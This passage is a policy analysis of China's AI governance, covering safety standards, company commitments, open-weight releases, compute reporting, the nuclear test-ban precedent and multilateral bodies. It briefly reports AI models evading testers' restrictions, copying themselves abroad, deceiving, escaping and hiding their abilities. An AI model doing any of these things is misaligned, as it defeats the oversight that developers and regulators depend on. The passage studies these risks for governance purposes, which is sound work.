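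TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, which identifies 11 security threats. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against a more capable system.

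China has a well-developed system for emergencies, and officials have begun to fit AI into it. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But the list also includes breaches of network data, so AI's inclusion is weak evidence of how severe an accident officials have in mind.

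In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity and follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It says companies should automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs and act quickly when something goes wrong. Concordia AI notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, so a company could follow it and still have no plan for a model that had copied itself to a server abroad.

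Progress towards a general AI law is slow. The amended Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions AI risk monitoring and assessment, but Concordia AI found that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Experts have offered drafts, but the government's work is still at an early stage, and a commitment that needed legal penalties might have to wait for the law.

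### What companies promise and what they do

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, voluntarily committed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to check alignment and fix security flaws promptly. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

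Companies' disclosures lag behind their promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not disclosed the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, but it also failed Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and its reviewers reward openness, so a company that tests carefully in private would still score badly.

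Outside tests fill part of the gap. In November 2025 CAICT tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. It measured, among other things, how often an untrained person could get complete attack code from a model. Concordia AI judged the same results more harshly, concluding that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. Concordia AI also tracks 15 developers worldwide on risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces the project, says that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and are not independently verified. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

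In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more demanding framework with two kinds of threshold. When a model nears a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the safety policies of the leading American companies, but its main author is a state-backed laboratory and no commercial developer has to adopt it.

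Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for safety testing. The shortage is real, but it is also a convenient excuse, since companies still find the computing power to train new models. There were signs of change in the autumn of 2026, when Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.

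### Open weights give regulators one chance

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). By the time British testers reported in August that the model had evaded their restrictions, anyone could already have downloaded it, and neither Moonshot nor the CAC could recall the copies.

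Modified copies make the problem worse. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. TC260 acknowledges in the third edition of its framework that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that a developer can't repair every copy. It had already warned in the second edition that open models would help criminals train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of the flaws that spread from open models, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment called unsatisfying.

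Beijing has so far accepted the risks of releasing model weights openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. Open weights attract foreign users and let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models. They also let banks, ministries and the army run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off their access.

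A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason not to worry. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for mass cyberattacks but weaker for biology, where one small group with rented computers might need only a few good answers. The engineer may also be biased, because Zhipu builds its reputation by releasing model weights.

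Several Chinese scholars want graded rules for releasing AI models. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive models. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise a biological or chemical weapon.

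Officials have taken some steps in this direction, though perhaps for other reasons. In 2026 the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Officials there raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, which suggests they were worried about losing a valuable asset. New export controls on AI followed in the autumn, though Concordia AI judged that these were "not the end of open weight". Officials could later use controls designed to protect Chinese technology to hold back a model that is dangerous to everyone.

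### One order, from the leadership to a data centre

China has no agreement to report every training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but if it made one, many official bodies would each have to carry out part of it.

The Standing Committee would approve the commitment and the foreign ministry would sign it. The wording could cause the first failure at this stage. Unless the Central Military Commission gave the armed forces a matching order, a run at a military site would go unreported, and the civilian officials in charge of the reports might not know about it.

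A central commission would then choose a lead agency. Ding Xuexiang's science and technology commission might prefer the planners, who know the data centres, while Cai Qi's cyberspace commission would presumably choose the CAC. If neither gave way, the order could sit for months, as the Third Plenum's instruction on AI safety did.

The lead agency would have to write a new regulation, because the existing rules apply to public services and not to training. Other ministries would co-sign it and raise objections. The planning commission could argue that reporting would burden companies already short of chips, and ask for a higher reporting threshold.

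Someone must also define a training run, and TC260 is the likely author. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵,

which is just under the limit. If the developer then spent another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The company would have to report the model only if the standard added the two stages together. Companies help to write TC260's documents, and they would know exactly which definition spared them.

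Provincial planning officials would pass the rule on to data centre operators. Officials in a province such as Liaoning, which is promoting its own AI industry, would have little incentive to find violations. An operator can see how many chips a customer rents and how much power the chips use, but not necessarily what they are computing. A developer could also split a training run between data centres in two provinces, so that neither operator saw anything unusual.

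The developer would file the report. Its engineers know the true figure, and the agreement would depend heavily on their honesty. The CAC could check the report using the method that officials describe for the third framework, in which a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result and the regulator makes spot checks. The CAC would need to borrow experts from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to read the computing logs, and it might need the police to enter a building if the owner refused access.

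The Ministry of State Security would probably object to the last step, sending the report abroad. A complete list of large runs would reveal how much computing power China has, how well its own chips perform and perhaps which companies use smuggled American ones. Officials could satisfy the ministry by removing those details, but a foreign government could then do little to check the list.

Beijing could easily find the large data centres, since it approves and supplies many of them. The weak points are the definition of what the rules cover, training runs that are split up, and the final report, because in each case the person who knows the facts has a reason not to disclose them.

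### Campaigns, independence and the power to compel

Critics say Chinese regulators are not independent. The CAC answers to the Party, and CAICT, which tests models, belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry. Officials also don't present themselves as the industry's adversaries. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网 that China's approach leaves room for mistakes and "runs alongside" companies as the technology develops. If leaders decided that a model was vital to competition with America, no regulator could be expected to hold it back. The White House's treatment of CAISI suggests that American testers have limited independence too, but American companies also face courts, state laws and a press that officials don't control.

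Critics also point out that Chinese agencies often enforce rules in campaigns. They remove accounts and punish companies for two or four months, then move on to other problems. This can work for deepfakes, because the offending material is public and a campaign frightens others into removing theirs. It is poorly suited to training runs, which may last for months, leave little public trace and could begin the week after a campaign ends.

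The state, however, has power over any company it decides to confront. The industry ministry punished Alibaba within weeks for reporting the Log4j flaw to Americans first, and engineers at private AI companies now need permission to travel. No developer could openly defy an order from the Standing Committee to stop training a model, whereas an American president who gave the same order would probably have to defend it in court.

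That power is greatest when leaders already know what they want stopped. It would make a halt (level 5) easier to impose in China than in the United States, at least on a dozen large companies with known data centres. It is much less useful for finding violations that nobody has reported. The resistance to the data inventory suggests that even large, closely watched firms can withhold information when the demand comes from a mid-ranking agency rather than the top leadership. A reporting rule would need permanent staff rather than a campaign. They would have to understand the models, read routine company reports every month and be able to keep their jobs when they bring bad news about a national champion.

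## How China came to accept limits on weapons

China's leaders have accepted outside limits on a vital military technology before. In the 1990s China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed a treaty against nuclear tests and renounced chemical weapons, although it had long condemned nuclear treaties as a trick by the superpowers. Several officials and scientists who took part later talked to foreign researchers, so outsiders know more about these decisions than about any the Party has made on AI.

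### From denouncing treaties to joining them

In 1961, three years before China's first nuclear test, Premier Zhou Enlai said that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. In 1968 the *People's Daily* called the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "a big nuclear collusion of the United States and the Soviet Union". In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on two decades of talks between Washington and Beijing, Medeiros (2002) traces much of this hostility to nonproliferation to self-interest. Until 1964 Chinese leaders feared that a treaty would stop them from getting the bomb.

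Once China's leaders had the bomb, they became more careful about helping others get it. In 1965 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said it was "unrealistic" to ask China to help make atomic bombs, and Beijing reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. But in the early 1980s China sold nuclear materials without international safeguards to Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, and it helped Pakistan's weapons programme. Chinese leaders were also still calling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a "conspiracy" as late as 1978.

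China began debating internally whether to join the NPT around the end of 1987. By then, Medeiros found, Chinese arms-control officials had noticed that membership would require little more of China, which had already made most of the same promises. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun cutting their arsenals, which weakened the complaint that only the weak had to disarm, and many developing countries had joined. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, leaders also wanted to end China's diplomatic isolation. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Beijing announced that August, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, that it would join too, and did so in 1992.

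The NPT was unequal in China's favour, because it lets China and the four other countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. Even so, Beijing kept its distance from the treaty. Sha Zukang, later China's chief arms-control diplomat, recalled in an interview for the Wilson Center (2016) that China issued a statement of reservations when it joined.

China accepted limits on chemical weapons more easily. Japan had used them against Chinese troops in the 1930s and 1940s, and China had supported a ban since the 1970s. It took part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed it in 1993 with 130 other countries and ratified it in 1997. The convention allows intrusive inspections, so China's ratification is evidence that Beijing can tolerate foreign inspectors under rules that it helped write and that bind everyone.

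### New beliefs or new tactics?

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, asked in a 1996 article, *Learning Versus Adaptation*, whether Chinese leaders had changed their beliefs. He distinguished learning, in which leaders come to think that mutual restraint makes China safer, from adaptation, in which they still rely on China's own strength and sign treaties when doing so requires them to give up little or when refusing would be embarrassing. Johnston leaned towards adaptation. His evidence included Chinese strategic writings, conversations with Chinese specialists and the record of what China had given up.

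China had signed agreements on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, but Gill and Medeiros judge in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that none of them really limited its nuclear arsenal. The test ban did, so China's acceptance of it is harder to explain as a gesture that gave up little. Johnston returned to the test ban in *Social States* (2008) and argued that concern for status can restrain leaders even when a treaty requires sacrifices and brings no material reward.

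Medeiros gives more weight to American pressure. He interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 Americans, and read Chinese documents, including restricted writings and years of newspapers from the nuclear and aerospace industries. He then compared how China behaved on nuclear and missile exports when Washington offered rewards or threatened sanctions.

He finds that American policy did not influence China's decisions to join the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that American pressure later made China keep its promises more strictly. In 1996, for example, the United States threatened sanctions because a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. China promised not to help any nuclear facility outside international safeguards, and the next year it published detailed export rules. It also agreed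 not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran, although the NPT would have allowed it, in return for better relations with the United States and access to American nuclear technology.

Pressure achieved much less on missiles. China did not help design the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement among supplier countries, and its leaders did not accept that selling missiles was wrong in itself. They read their promises narrowly, and companies kept selling parts and know-how.

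Medeiros also describes the growth of a Chinese expert community. In 1983 a defence research centre had an arms-control group of three to five people. By 2002 the community numbered in the hundreds and included diplomats, officers, weapons scientists and academics, many of whom had learned the subject from foreign colleagues. They helped China negotiate agreements and then carry out the ones it signed. It is much less certain that they changed the leaders' beliefs. Medeiros acknowledges that interviewees can be self-serving, and both American negotiators and Chinese experts had reason to exaggerate their influence.

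Events in 1999 fit adaptation better than learning. That January a large Chinese delegation went to Washington with detailed positions on a treaty to stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. In the spring the Clinton administration stepped up its plans for missile defence, which Beijing feared would neutralise its small arsenal. China then tied the proposed treaty to negotiations on weapons in space, which Washington opposed, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva stalled. Chinese leaders would have had less reason to hold the treaty back if they had been convinced that it made China safer.

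### The test ban, step by step

In October 1993, China announced that it wanted a nuclear test ban "no later than 1996". The date gave its scientists three more years to test, though it sounded like a promise to move quickly. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Beijing did not want a treaty before 1996 because it wanted to continue testing.

China used the time to test nuclear weapons at about twice its usual pace. Gill and Medeiros count six tests in the 25 months from June 1994 to July 1996. China carried out 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, an average of about three every 25 months. It also tested in July and August, outside its normal season. Russia, the United States and Britain had all stopped by the end of 1992. France resumed testing in 1995 but finished in January 1996, leaving China as the only one of the five still testing.

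China's reputation suffered more with each nuclear test. Japan froze grant aid in 1995, and crowds in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested at Chinese embassies about the test site near their borders. Developing countries, which Beijing claimed to champion, overwhelmingly wanted the test ban treaty.

Within China, the weapons laboratories and much of the military argued for delay. They said that China was "not technically ready" for a test ban, though they did not reject one in principle. The United States had a costly programme for checking its warheads without exploding them, and Chinese scientists worried that they could not do the same. They also feared that American missile defences would widen the gap. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake and that economic growth needed a peaceful world. Sha, who led the delegation in Geneva,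 was especially active in making this case to military leaders.

People did not always side with their own institutions. Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the delegation, had written in 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development". In early 1996, Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a complete ban "unreasonable".

China's most contentious demand in the Geneva test-ban talks was an exemption for "peaceful nuclear explosions". India Environment Portal reports that Beijing wanted to keep the option of using them for large construction projects, mining and oil production, and offered strict monitoring. Other delegations objected that weapons designers could learn as much from a peaceful explosion as from a military one. On 6 June 1996, China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, said China would accept a temporary ban on peaceful explosions if a review conference reconsidered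 the question, which diplomats expected to happen in about ten years (Los Angeles Times' *China, in Treaty Talks, Drops Call for Nuclear Tests*). China conducted another nuclear test two days later.

Gill and Medeiros think the demand probably served to stall the talks until the scientists finished their work, or to leave the military a way to test later. The timing supports this view, because China made its main concessions shortly after announcing that it needed only one more test. Some Chinese officials may also have believed in the civilian uses, but Beijing dropped the demand quickly once it no longer needed the delay.

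China's objections to inspection lasted longer. Under the treaty, a worldwide network of seismic and other stations monitors for explosions, and suspicious signals can lead to an inspection on the ground. Sha wanted requests for inspections to be based mainly on data from this network. He said satellites and other "national technical means" could play a supporting role, but that countries' capabilities varied greatly and any such data had to be reliable and lawfully obtained. China was "categorically against" inspections that began with "human intelligence", meaning information from spies or informants (United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996)). The Independent reported at the time that Beijing feared the West would use inspections to gather intelligence. Under the final compromise, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the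 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. In its announcement, the Chinese government (1996) said the country had a "capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" and praised at length the scientists, workers and soldiers who had built it. The leadership had overruled the weapons scientists, but only after letting them complete an intense series of tests. It may also have had more confidence in the arsenal than foreigners assumed. Beijing said in 1999 that it had mastered the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, though it was defending itself against an American accusation that it had stolen the designs.

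China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996 but has never ratified it. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford summary sympathetic to Beijing, says that China had insisted that every country able to test nuclear weapons join before the treaty took full legal force. India refused to sign, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China said that it would not resume testing and would eventually ratify, but Medeiros saw few signs that it would ratify before the United States did.

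China therefore got most of the diplomatic credit for the treaty without admitting inspectors. Isachenkov and Keaten (2026) report in *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests* that the American government made this accusation in February 2026. Nobody can demand an inspection to settle the matter until the treaty is in force.

### Why China refuses three-way nuclear talks

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States wanted China to join any successor treaty. On the day New START expired, China said it would not join talks "at this stage" (Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'* (2026)). Three weeks later, its foreign ministry called the demand "unfair and unrealistic" because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones (Yeni Şafak's *China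 rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026)).

The disparity is real, but Beijing has changed its terms before. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" cuts, and Gill and Medeiros thought in 2000 that it might add conditions about the quality of the weapons. The United States and Russia have since cut their arsenals by much more than half, but China still hasn't joined and is enlarging its own.

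China has not refused all contact. An American delegation was due to meet Chinese officials separately in Geneva on 24 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Delegation Holds Back-to-Back Talks with Russia and China* (2026). The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control treaties, argued in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* that Washington should propose talks with Beijing alone. The group saw no sign that the Trump administration had offered China talks on arms control or on reducing nuclear risks since returning to office in 2025. China's refusal may therefore be partly about the format of the talks.

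Four conditions separate the test ban from the three-way talks.

| Condition | Test ban, 1996 | Three-way talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status | The same rule for everyone: no tests | Beijing objects to being grouped with two much larger arsenals |
| Enough capability already secured | Leaders declared the arsenal effective after a last series of tests | China is still building |
| Tolerable inspection | Based mainly on a shared international network | Would probably mean counting warheads and missiles, which China keeps secret |
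| Respected experts at home | Arms-control diplomats argued for signing, against weapons scientists who wanted more tests | No public sign of a similar group in favour |

China also faced broader outside pressure in 1996, when refusing limits would have meant defying most of the developing world. In 2026 the demand came mainly from Washington.

### How the conditions apply to AI

Equal status would be easy to write into an AI agreement. A cap on the size of training runs could set the same limit for every country, as the test ban did. The cap would leave China behind, but so did the test ban, since the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests to China's 45. American chip controls would be a bigger obstacle. If they stayed in place, Beijing could argue that the common rule was unequal in practice, and it might hold up an agreement over the controls, as it did over missile defence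 in 1999.

The second condition is much harder to meet. China could stop nuclear testing while it was behind because a small nuclear force can deter a large one if enough of it survives an attack. There is no known level of AI that would be enough in the same way. A company whose models are half a year behind loses customers even if the models are good, and generals may worry about a similar gap. Leaders could more easily accept a ban on one use of AI, since they would give up little that they wanted. One example is the understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

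The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. Nuclear weapons hardly changed during the two and a half years of test-ban talks. Several generations of AI models would appear in a negotiation of that length, so a level of capability that satisfied Chinese leaders at the start might look inadequate by the end. If the deadline for a cap were set far in advance, developers in both countries would also have reason to start their largest training runs before it took effect, just as China doubled its rate of testing before the ban.

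Negotiators would also have to agree on what to limit. The 1996 test ban covered all nuclear explosions, which seismometers can usually detect. AI has no agreed measure of capability, and a count of computing operations can change with the definition of a training run. Negotiators would probably argue over exemptions, as they did over peaceful nuclear explosions. A government could ask to exempt models for medicine or science, although a model that designs drugs may also help to design poisons. Beijing already uses a very narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban.

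China's position on inspection in 1996 gives a fairly clear idea of what it would accept for AI. It preferred instruments shared by every member and distrusted evidence that only the richest intelligence services could collect. No international network monitors data centres. Satellites could find the largest ones, and Beijing conceded a supporting role for such evidence. But a hidden training run would most likely be revealed by an employee, and China rejected such "human intelligence" outright. An AI agreement would need meters or secure chips that Chinese engineers had helped to design and could check themselves.

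Of these conditions, China comes closest to meeting the need for respected experts. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have the standing to argue for restraint on AI, and the community around them has grown quickly. But they don't build the leading commercial models. The engineers who do mostly work for companies, and few of them have argued publicly for a limit. Zou and the weapons physicists, by contrast, worked for the institutions that the test ban would restrict, so they could tell leaders with authority what China would lose.

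Missile exports are a better comparison for AI than nuclear tests, because China's AI companies are privately owned and, like the missile makers, have customers to lose. China's nuclear industry was small and centralised, and the laboratories that wanted more tests had no customers. When Beijing promised in 1997 to stop selling cruise missiles to Iran, some of the companies that made them objected because they would lose revenue. Officials at Polytechnologies, an arms exporter with military ties, had earlier told the Foreign Ministry that raising money for China's modernisation was their "number one mission" and that it was wrong to sacrifice it "for the sake of foreign affairs". China's AI companies could make a similar argument about AI+, which is also government policy.

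The state has more control over companies now than it had over arms exporters in the 1980s. It could probably force the largest AI developers to obey a cap, but it would still have to decide what to offer them. In 1996 the leadership gave the weapons scientists two years of tests and a public tribute. An AI company that gave up its next model would also want to know who would compensate its investors and whether its American competitors had stopped too.

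## China in multilateral AI bodies

China has joined nearly every international forum on civilian AI that was open to it, and in July 2026 it founded one of its own. In these forums it has endorsed many principles, including some about keeping AI under human control. But it has signed nothing that would require a Chinese developer to slow down, hold back a model or let foreigners test one.

| Forum | Date | What China did | Binding force |
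|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Signed the declaration | None |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Did not sign the ministers' statement | None |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | February 2025, February 2026 | Endorsed both declarations | None |
| UN General Assembly | July 2024 | Sponsored a resolution on building AI capacity | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Joined the consensus that created them | None |
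| UN Security Council briefing | September 2026 | Sat as a permanent member | None |
| REAIM summits on military AI | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Endorsed the first text but not the next two | None |
| Autonomous weapons talks, Geneva | Position set out in 2018 | Backed a narrow ban on use | None so far |
| WAICO | July 2026 | Founded it, then ratified the agreement | A treaty, but with no limit on developers |

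### The AI summits

The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models and described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. Chinese officials have given much the same reason for taking part ever since. They want a say in the rules, and they don't want safety to become a reason for denying China technology.

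Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without adequate safeguards. This is the closest any summit text has come to limiting what companies build. China did not sign it, and it is unclear why. The Chinese company Zhipu joined a separate set of company commitments at the same summit, so Beijing apparently did not object to its developers promising safeguards.

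The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 was less demanding and dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay by Basu (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, Vice President JD Vance told the summit that America's priority was to win the AI race, and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. China therefore looked more cooperative than the United States without promising anything beyond what it had accepted at Bletchley. China and the United States both endorsed another voluntary declaration in New Delhi a year later.

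### China's proposals and the United Nations

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The text China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission opens with a call for governments to give development and security equal weight. The Initiative also proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and supports talks "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". It opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American chip controls. A government that endorsed the whole text would endorse this complaint along with the safety proposals.

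Later documents added detail but set no limits on AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) lists the aims of the July 2024 Shanghai Declaration, which include promoting AI, keeping it safe and improving people's understanding of it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers subjects including data centres, technical standards and safety. The plan describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and calls for a widely recognised safety framework, but does not specify what developers would have to do under one.

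China has also worked through the UN General Assembly, where it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024. That July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution by consensus. Basu says the Chinese resolution links AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia now lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on the same theme. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither concerns the training of frontier models.

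In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. International law professor Magliveras (2026) points out that such UN initiatives can't produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. China can therefore support both bodies without risking limits on its companies. The panel could, however, help governments agree on how serious the dangers of AI are.

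Beijing also has reason to prefer the UN because developing countries, which China says it speaks for, have most of the votes in the General Assembly. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues that China favours UN processes run by governments over those that also give companies and civic groups a seat. His comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

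Some Chinese experts want the UN to have real authority. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, argues that national rules cannot effectively constrain a technology that crosses borders, and that no country can escape its effects. It calls for an "authoritative and efficient" global system centred on the UN. People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and CAICT contributed to the report. The Chinese government supports a central role for the UN but has not publicly proposed giving it power over developers.

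The Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but China could veto any that applied to it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, but a briefing doesn't commit any country to act. The next day in Washington, Xi repeated that AI must be "always under human control".

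### Military AI and autonomous weapons

At an earlier Security Council meeting, in July 2023, China's ambassador asked governments to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur". China's position in the UN's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons is much narrower than this suggests. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

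China also defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover hardly any. Under its position paper that year, a weapon would count only if it was lethal, acted without human control throughout its task, could not be stopped once started, killed regardless of the circumstances or target, and taught itself new abilities beyond what people expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets would fall outside the definition if its operator could still call it back.

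The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any participating country can hold them up. But China also abstained in December 2023, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by a large majority, in a vote no single country could block.

China has become less willing to sign texts on military AI as the texts have become more specific. It endorsed the general call to action at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023 as the start of a series on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries backed a more practical "blueprint for action", but China did not. Its foreign ministry said it would remain "open and constructive" and pointed to Xi's own Initiative. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the text, and China and the United States were not among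 them.

Probably the army objected to guidance that might affect its plans, and no civilian ministry could have overruled it. China may also dislike forums started by Western countries and their allies, but that can't be the whole reason, because it signed at Bletchley, in Paris and in The Hague.

### Outside the network of safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has been the main multilateral setting for shared testing (level 2). It had no Chinese member when governments formed it in November 2024, and the reasons for China's absence are still unclear.

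Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, researchers who favour cooperation with China, argue in The Wire China that leaving Chinese institutions out made cooperation less likely. The damage is hard to measure, but the CnAISDA members that test models missed the chance to compare methods with the network's institutes.

Exclusion also hurts Chinese testers more than foreign ones. Britain's institute could examine Moonshot's Kimi K3 without being in a network with China, because anyone can download the model. Chinese testers can't download the leading American models, so officials in Beijing depend heavily on what American companies choose to publish. TC260 relied on such publications for the cases of deception and escape in its 2026 framework.

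It was reasonable to be cautious about sharing full results on dangerous skills, but institutes could share methods for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities without revealing a list of software flaws. An all-or-nothing approach to membership prevents this safer exchange too.

The exclusion also made it easier for Beijing to complain about exclusive groups. The exclusion probably didn't cause China to set up its own organisation, since the 2023 Initiative had called for an international institution a year before the network existed.

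### How WAICO came about

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, together with the Action Plan. Basu found the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". Xi promoted it that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officials were inviting countries to join.

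On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The next day Xi called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

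SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members of WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, India, Japan or any country in the European Union. China is the only member with companies near the AI frontier.

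China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries were now founding members, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. He still referred to preparations to set up the organisation.

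### What WAICO can do

According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries, and address risks together. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI, where its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

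A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members. It must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. Magliveras describes no veto for China, so in principle smaller countries could outvote it.

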